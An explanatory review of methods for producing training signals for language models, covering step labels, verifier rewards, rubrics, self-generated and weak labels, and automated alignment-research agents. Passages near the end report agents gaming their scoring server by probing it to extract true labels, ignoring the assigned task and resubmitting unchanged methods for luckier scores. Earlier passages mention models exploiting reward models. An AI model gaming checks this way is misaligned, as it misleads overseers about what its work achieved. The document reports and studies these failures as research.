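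The language model in this comparison had already learned from human-written solutions, which seem to have mattered more than the step labels. Uesato and colleagues also started from a model that had seen only five examples and rewarded it for correct final answers. It still answered 83% of the problems correctly, but 12.4% of those correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 3.7% for a model that had learned from human solutions and received the same reward.

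Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected far more step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People working for OpenAI labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, creating a collection called PRM800K. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution to compare with.

The software mostly showed labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the reward model has missed, so labelling it is especially informative. In a smaller experiment where a model replaced the labellers, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

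A reward model trained on step labels is called a process reward model. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and here the score of a solution was the product of these probabilities. A single step with a low probability can therefore give a long solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

This reward model chose a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, selecting from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions to each, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The same language model wrote all the solutions, so the gain came entirely from better selection.

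However, the two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the one trained on final answers had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models. Their large process reward model replaced the labellers and labelled one set of solutions both step by step and as a whole. Step labels still worked clearly better. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato's team saw little difference because a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of final-answer labels, and the advantage appears only with more step labels.

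### Labels from continued solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with repeated attempts. A model takes a solution up to a certain step and continues it several times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. The step can then get one of two labels:

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

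soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (all continuations)

A problem from PRM800K shows how this can go wrong. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. With x as the numerator, x / (3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. Suppose a solution contains the step 5x = 6x − 7 because the model did not double the 7. Of eight continuations from that step, five keep the error and reach 7, while three go back to the original equation, correct the error and reach 14. The soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1, although a person would have marked the step as wrong.

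Correct steps can also be labeled wrong if the problem is so hard that every continuation fails. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time, whether the step was right and the rest is difficult or the step was wrong and the model sometimes recovers. The label therefore depends both on whether the step is correct and on how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there.

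Even these noisy labels raised accuracy. Wang and colleagues used hard labels from eight continuations to train a process reward model, then rewarded the language model Mistral-7B after every step. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the reward model had learned only from final answers. On GSM8K it rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8%.

### Three sources of step labels compared

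Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared human labels with both kinds of automatic label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained reward models on the human labels in PRM800K, on labels from a judge model that read each step, and on labels from continued solutions. They then tested how well each reward model chose among eight solutions to each problem and, on ProcessBench, how well it identified the first wrong step in a solution or recognized that there was none.

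| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Right answers when choosing among eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Continued solutions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Continued solutions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

Human labels, judge labels and all the other methods tested worked almost equally well for choosing among eight solutions. Taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than any of the reward models. The test is also a weak measure of how well a reward model judges steps, because it doesn't penalize choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

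ProcessBench separates the sources much better. Its score is high only if a reward model both locates errors and recognises correct solutions. On olympiad problems, the three sources failed in different ways:

- With human labels, the reward model located 36% of the errors and recognised 87% of the correct solutions.
- With judge labels, it located 25% and recognised 97%, so it was too lenient.
- With labels from the Qwen team's continued solutions, it located 13% and recognised 41%, so it often found fault with correct work.

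The last result is consistent with many correct steps in hard problems being labeled bad because every continuation from them failed. On the easy GSM8K problems, where continuations usually succeed, labels based on continuations gave the best score, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels.

The human advantage on harder problems is substantial, but it may not come only from human judgement. The automatic labels covered different solutions from the ones in PRM800K, which OpenAI had chosen for their convincing mistakes. To isolate the effect of the labeller, the judge model would have to label the PRM800K solutions. Newer models have also long surpassed the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

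Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping only the solutions for which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was, which removed about 60% of the data. A reward model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the continuation labels.

More recent checks suggest that automatic step labels are often right outside mathematics too. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers corrected 46 of the 450 automatic labels they read. They saw each label before judging it, which may have made them more inclined to agree. For *PRO-Step* (2026), researchers judged the steps of 50 attempts to answer questions by searching for documents, and agreed with the labelling model 84% of the time. When a leading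 model repeated the labelling, it agreed closely with the original labels on steps that gave an answer (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but much less on steps of pure reasoning (0.12). The labels for reasoning steps recorded whether the reasoning added useful new information, which is partly a matter of opinion.

Using continuations to label steps requires a known final answer to check them against. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a method that aims to produce step labels without people or known answers, by using more computation to check each solution. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions another approach, in which researchers train step checkers with formal verification tools.

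### Reinforcement learning against verifiers

If a program can check the final answer, developers can often do without step labels. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this with its model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training started from a pretrained model, with no human-written solutions to imitate. The model generated 16 answers to each question. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran code against tests. It rewarded correct answers and gave equal weight to a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

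Training compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If we ignore the format reward and four of the 16 answers are right, those four get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes everything in the right answers more probable, including any mistakes, and everything in the wrong ones less probable. But over many questions, a reasoning habit that usually leads to right answers becomes more probable, even though nobody has labelled any steps. When all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from questions where some of its answers are right and others are wrong.

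During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The training run graded about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 70 times as many as people labelled for PRM800K, and each additional grade required almost no additional resources.

DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because the language model tended to exploit them in long training runs, so they needed retraining. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company had tried process reward models early on but gave them up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

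People still contributed the questions, the known answers and the tests. They also influenced how the reasoning was written. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to follow, so for the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It also rewarded the model for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

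For general requests with no checkable answer, DeepSeek did use reward models. It trained one to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. It applied these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because the model could learn to exploit them if they were used for longer.

A verifier that checks only the final answer will also reward correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The AIME results don't measure how often R1-Zero's reasoning was sound, and Uesato's results show that a model can give many right answers for wrong reasons. Sound reasoning matters much more to a student who wants to learn the method or a mathematician who needs a proof than to a user who needs only a number, so step labels may remain useful for teaching and proofs.

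### How a rubric becomes a reward

A good medical reply may have to give a dose, explain a risk and ask about symptoms, and no single comparison with a known answer covers all of this. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore used a separate rubric for each question. A judge model decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

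reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the reply meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for those about avoiding a common mistake. A check against a known answer is the special case with only one criterion.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose a reply applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and calls for caution, but recommends all 780 units. It meets criteria worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, for a reward of 0.38. A short reply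 that recommends 150 units and explains the danger of going faster, without showing the calculation, meets criteria worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.49. The safe reply scores only a little higher because a weighted sum lets good working partly make up for a dangerous dose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This usually worked better than adding up fixed weights, perhaps because the judge could treat a serious mistake as decisive. Compared with a judge that scored replies without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench's health conversations and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions.

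They then compared different sources of rubrics by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with the reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Generated rubrics, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
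| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, written with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the model the reference answer improved the rubrics it generated by 3.9 points, and the bicarbonate example suggests why. The formula is enough to write a criterion about the calculation, but a criterion that asks for a starting dose of 150 units requires the fact that doctors begin with a partial correction, which the reference answer supplies. The reference answer was also more useful as the basis for a rubric than when shown directly to the judge.

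Human-written rubrics did no better than rubrics generated from a reference answer, even though HealthBench's own grading uses the physicians' rubrics. The difference of 1.1 points may be noise. In another of the paper's comparisons, training with what seems to be the same kind of generated rubric led to a score of 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial for generating rubrics. Their employer, Scale AI, sells human-made training data, so it has an interest in that conclusion. In this experiment, the expert only had to supply an answer, not write the rubric. A more capable model could also make up for much of the information lost when there was no reference answer. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without one led to a score of 34.2%, close to the result with human-written rubrics.

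### Generated rubrics beside physicians' rubrics

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compares physicians' criteria with model-generated ones. One HealthBench question comes from a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. Under the physicians' rubric, a reply earns points for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby, and loses 10 points for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself. The rubric generated by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, covers the need for an urgent transfer and some warning signs but contains no such details.

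The rubric also gives five of its ten criteria the wrong sign. The model had instructions to give negative points to harmful behaviour, but it gave −5 to the criterion "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". A judge that awards points for every criterion met would therefore penalise a careful reply. The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a reply that did everything right would score zero. Similar mistakes in other rubrics may explain why physician-written replies averaged −0.04 under this model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians' own.

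As a remedy, Dhole first showed the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. Measured by textual similarity, the share of the physicians' criteria with no close match among the generated ones fell from 56% to 41%. The correlation between scores from generated and physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. For the woman in labour, only one of 12 criteria still had the wrong sign, though several repeated the same point.

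These comparisons treat the physicians' rubric as the only right one, so a sensible criterion that no physician thought of counts as an error. A larger model would probably avoid the confusion over signs. But the missing first-aid details are harder to excuse, because a model trained on the rubric gets no reward for advice that the criteria leave out.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Training against a rubric will sooner or later produce bad replies that meet all the criteria, because such replies earn full reward. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for these replies before training. In their simplest example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the reply names Paris, so a reply that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

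Their method, RubricArmor, repeats a short cycle:

1. An attacking model writes a reply that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the reply substantially worse.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric.
4. The method keeps the revision if the bad reply now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

The cycle runs at most seven times and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one test, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most repairs sharpen existing criteria.

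Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Across nine sets of pairs, rubrics from a single prompt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad replies. In reinforcement learning, RubricArmor gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures, most of them win rates.

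Models that already write better rubrics may gain less. On JudgeBench, one of the test collections, the attacks raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GLM-5.1 still gained about five points.

One model plays all the roles, so a defect it can't detect will remain after every round. If the model fails to identify 780 units of bicarbonate as too much, it won't confirm an attack that recommends that amount. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare their method with expert-written rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the gap to experts it closes.

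### Rubrics learned from expert writing

Experts have already written much that models can learn from without new labels. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used published papers to train a model to write rubrics. They removed one section from each paper, such as the introduction, and had models write a replacement. Leading models, used as judges, chose the model-written sections over the human originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With ordinary generated rubrics, the model-written sections won every comparison.

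The rubrics caused this by listing everything in the paper that a section could mention. Models scored well by summarising the whole paper in every section, while the human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

Li and colleagues then had another model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for generating rubrics to maximize how far the human originals scored above the models' versions. On held-out papers, the average score of the human originals rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of the models' versions fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded choosing the right details and keeping to the section's purpose.

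This method assumes that the human text is better, so it could also learn to reward harmless habits that happen to distinguish people from models. One check suggests that it also learned to reward good writing, since human papers beat GPT-5.6's versions by 1.39 points when they were well written but by only 0.37 when they were poorly written.

The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, scoring it on a scale where the human originals score 10. After the first round, the model scored highly on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on a newly learned set fell from 10.4 to 7.0 because it had become worse in ways the first rubrics didn't cover. After a second round that included the new rubrics, it scored at least 9.6 on all three sets, compared with 8.1 before training, and slightly more than the best of the other models tested.

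Results on other kinds of writing were mixed. Scores for story continuations rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but scores for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, perhaps because the judge used in training was too weak. In small blind tests, the method's developers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 16 of 18 paper sections and 19 of 20 story continuations. These tests did not compare the model with human experts or check whether the paper sections were factually accurate.

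### What laboratories still buy from people

Companies still pay for professional judgement, partly because they need it for rubrics. HealthBench contains about 48,000 criteria from clinicians. Physicians could no longer improve the replies of OpenAI's April 2025 models by editing them, but their criteria still define a good reply in HealthBench and in much of the research on generated rubrics.

Developers also hire large numbers of people to rate and criticise answers. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and that their employers had dismissed several for having AI do the work. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, a company that recruits such workers, told Cox that it hires people for their expertise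 and judgement, that its contracts forbid using language models, and that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

Contractors who use AI are difficult to catch. The instructions for those who review their work forbid AI-detection programs as unreliable, so reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished suspiciously fast. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

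When contractors copy labels from a chatbot, the buyer pays human rates for AI labels. These labels are likely to repeat the mistakes of the models they are supposed to correct, and human labels are most valuable where people and models make different mistakes. If such copying is common, some comparisons of human and AI labels may have found little difference partly because many of the human labels came from models.

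A complete ban on AI also has a drawback. The Skywork labellers did much better with AI assistants, search engines and a detailed protocol. The rules Cox describes forbid both copying an assistant's verdict and using an assistant to check a claim.

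## Training with no human labels or with weak ones

Verifiers need known answers, and good rubrics usually depend on an expert's reference answer. Researchers have therefore tried training models on labels the models produce themselves, or on labels from a much weaker model. This can reduce the human contribution to a sentence or two, but it removes the usual way to tell when training has gone wrong.

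### Majority votes as labels

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the known answer with a vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, a model-generated label that may be wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answers that match it.

In "TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning", models were trained on the test questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, but fell slightly on GPQA, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Qwen's gains may be a poor guide to other models, because even random rewards have improved its scores on such benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B improved less on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

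After training, Qwen's single answers were right more often than its majority vote had been before, although in theory a vote can only bring out an answer the model already favours. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by how training combines questions. Each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

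Wrong labels do little harm if their effects cancel out. Suppose each reward r, which is 1 or 0, has a probability ε of being flipped. The expected reward is then

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

Training compares each answer with the group average, so the constant ε cancels out. If 30% of rewards are flipped at random, the average update is 40% as large but points in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that random flips up to this rate preserve the direction. Flipping the same share by a single rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, destroyed the direction. Majority votes behaved much more like random flips, although training on the true answers still gave better final results.

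The method fails when errors follow a pattern. A model that answered 0 to every question would be perfectly consistent and earn full reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence first raise accuracy and later lower it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that pseudo-labels grew steadily less accurate before such a collapse. Ignoring the wrong labels kept training stable, but that requires knowing which labels are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities also become much more common as questions get harder, so pseudo-labels are least reliable on hard questions, where people would most like to replace human labels.

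The success of training without true answers also depends on pretraining. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that such training helped Qwen models in mathematics and science. It failed for Llama models, and for Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Zuo and colleagues had found gains for Llama, but they tested it mainly on the questions it had trained on, whereas Rahman and colleagues used new ones. A small Llama model learned from weak rewards after it had trained on worked reasoning.

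A few trusted labels can make untrusted ones much more useful. In *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks after training on majority votes and 46.7% after training with true answers to every question. With true answers to only 10% of the questions, the best method reached 47.9%. It used those answers to learn how the model's internal state differs between right and wrong attempts, then kept only the pseudo-labels that matched that pattern. Its small lead over full labelling may be due to chance, because it was the best of several methods.

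The researchers also tried the two approaches on setting credit limits for loans, with 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Adding majority votes on the unlabelled cases lowered the score by 3% compared with using the labelled cases alone. Filtering the votes as before raised it by 14%.

### Labels that predict one another

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for judgements, such as whether a claim is true or which of two replies is better. It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The hope is that such labels express a concept the model already has, such as truth. The score of a labelled set D is

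U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

- P(D) is the mutual predictability. For each example, the model reads all the other examples with their labels and gives a probability to this example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is at most 0.
- I(D) counts the contradictions. Each contradictory pair counts twice, once in each order.
- α sets the weight of predictability against consistency. The researchers usually started with 50.

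Their paper illustrates this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and claims 3 and 4 cannot both be true. Suppose claims 2 and 4 are labeled "true" and the others "false", and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after reading the other three. Then P is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42 and U is −21. If the labels of the two coding claims were swapped, the four labels would no longer fit a single concept, and if each probability then fell to 0.3, U would be −241.

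Labelling all four claims "true" is a harder case. The labels would be very easy to predict, perhaps with a probability of 0.95 each, and U would be −10 for predictability minus 4 for the contradictions, or −14. That beats the sensible labelling. The penalty alone can thus be too weak, and the search also removes contradictions directly:

1. It gives eight random examples random labels and resolves any contradictions.
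2. It picks another example, which may already have a label.
3. It gives this example the label the model considers most probable in view of the others.
4. If this contradicts another label, it tries the consistent combinations for the pair and keeps the one with the highest U.
5. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it accepts with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search.

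Suppose the random start labels claims 1 and 4 "true", and the search then picks claim 2. The model assigns a higher probability to "true" for claim 2, which contradicts the label of claim 1. Calling honesty more harmless fits better with the label on correct code, so the search keeps "true" for claim 2 and changes claim 1 to "false". The search also sometimes accepts a worse score, which helps it escape a bad start. With the published settings, it accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at the first step and 2% at the thousandth.

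Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. The table shows the models' accuracy on new examples for each source of training labels.

| Task | True labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 78.1% | not tested | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0% | not tested | 81.9% | 90.9% |
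| Which reply is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca)? | none exist | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, the model's own labels came within about a point of the true ones. The models were judging answers, so this doesn't show that they would produce better answers. The Alpaca result measures agreement with people, since the test standard was the majority of four human judgements. Each of the crowdworkers' training labels came from one person and was presumably noisier, so the model may have beaten single hurried judgements without understanding helpfulness better than people do.

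The method cannot identify an arbitrary preference. When the researchers decided that any poem mentioning the sun was better than one that didn't, the model's labels were no better than chance. The company's rule about medians would be difficult to identify for the same reason, since nothing in the examples indicates it.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, guided only by the statement that one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The researchers used those labels to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the high-quality human labels Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the unsupervised one did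 better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model scored both, so the result reflects preference more than accuracy.

In tests of the reward models themselves, human labels worked better than model labels when there were enough of them. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by Claude 4 Sonnet beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, most reward models did little better than chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

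### Three conditions that degrade these methods

Standard benchmarks may make unsupervised methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods under less convenient conditions. Some of the methods used prompts, and others used probes, which read a judgement from the model's internal state.

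**Prominent features unrelated to truth.** In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the question in the prompt was whether political statements were true, but most methods' labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than the truth.

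**Unbalanced data.** The methods learned from sequences of computer commands and then had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On mathematics, two kinds of probe did as well as usual when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right.

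**Impossible tasks.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. Every unsupervised method scored below 60% on a measure of this difference, where equal confidence in both gives about 50%. This included some methods that judged the mathematics well.

They tried combining many probes, which in some cases made the labels for political statements follow truth more than political leaning. They also tried adding training on easy examples with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. Neither remedy worked reliably. Probes trained only on easy examples ranked the command sequences correctly 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

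The experiments did not test fine-tuning or the search for mutually predictable labels, but they did test a prompting method that uses less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. The search therefore probably has the same weaknesses. Such failures are hard to notice in practice, because people would mainly use these methods where they have no true labels to check against.

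### Weak teachers and strong students

People may have to supervise systems whose work they can judge only imperfectly. Researchers simulate this with two language models. A small, weak model stands in for the people and labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers withhold the true labels from both models during this training, then use them to measure how well the stronger model does.

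The usual measure is the performance gap recovered. It works like the gap recovered in Ye and Benton's experiments, but starts from the teacher's accuracy:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student at 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, a PGR of 0.23, and one at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. PGR does not show how large the gap is. If the ceiling were 62%, a PGR of 0.97 would mean an improvement of less than 2 points.

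A student can outdo its teacher because it has some knowledge of its own. Suppose the strong model is 80% sure that reply A is better than reply B, and a teacher who is right 60% of the time picks B. If their errors are independent, the probability that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The corrected label still favours A, with a little less confidence. Without true labels, it is hard to decide how much weight to give the teacher's label and the student's own prediction. The student copies the teacher's mistakes if the teacher's label gets too much weight, and learns nothing if its own prediction does.

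### Agents that search for training methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an attempt to have AI agents find better ways of training on weak labels. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. The copies ran their own experiments, shared results in a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents had far more working time than the two researchers and started with the researchers' code.

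*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes methods that the agents found. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and combines the teacher's labels with the student's predictions, much as in the calculation above. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, trains the student on only the half of the examples whose labels best fit its internal representation of the data.

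The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the best method works in general. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they chose methods by their scores on the test data. Other datasets provide a better check. With its settings adjusted but its design unchanged, the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

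One of the leading methods also failed a production-scale test. When researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with a dataset of helpfulness preferences, the 0.5-point improvement was within the noise. They found that the pretrained model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, so letting it reason first might work better.

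The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted true labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries in which they found them.

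People still supplied the problem, the measure of success and the true labels used to calculate it. They also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting training examples. This very light guidance seems to have helped. Without it, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline, well short of the 0.97 they reached with it. Each condition had only one team of nine agents, so chance may explain part of the difference.

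### Ideas from experienced researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a follow-up in August 2026, tested human guidance more directly. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour. Several of these affect accuracy, such as making unsupported claims, agreeing with a user's mistakes and failing to admit uncertainty.

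A method's score was the geometric mean of its normalised gains on several benchmarks, so uneven gains lowered the score, and no gain on any one benchmark made it zero. Methods also had to preserve the model's general abilities. The best scores were 40% for reducing unsupported claims, 26% for reducing agreement with users' mistakes and 96% for reducing the exploitation of flaws in a task's reward. The leading method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

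Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison.

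In the more informative test, thirty runs that each started from one of the human proposals did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either. This differs from the April result, perhaps because the newer agents began with a shared survey of the research literature, which may already have contained much of what the experts would suggest.

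Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet had optimised for the same automated audit that produced these figures. The released model's training also had to cover many behaviours the audit didn't measure.

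### Errors that may go undetected

All these agents worked on problems with a score. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important safety research has no reliable score, and that automating it could produce convincing but wrong conclusions even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Its main example is an overall judgement of whether a new AI system is safe to release. Researchers cannot safely test how the system would behave when it could do serious harm, so they have to infer this from substitutes such as honesty tests.

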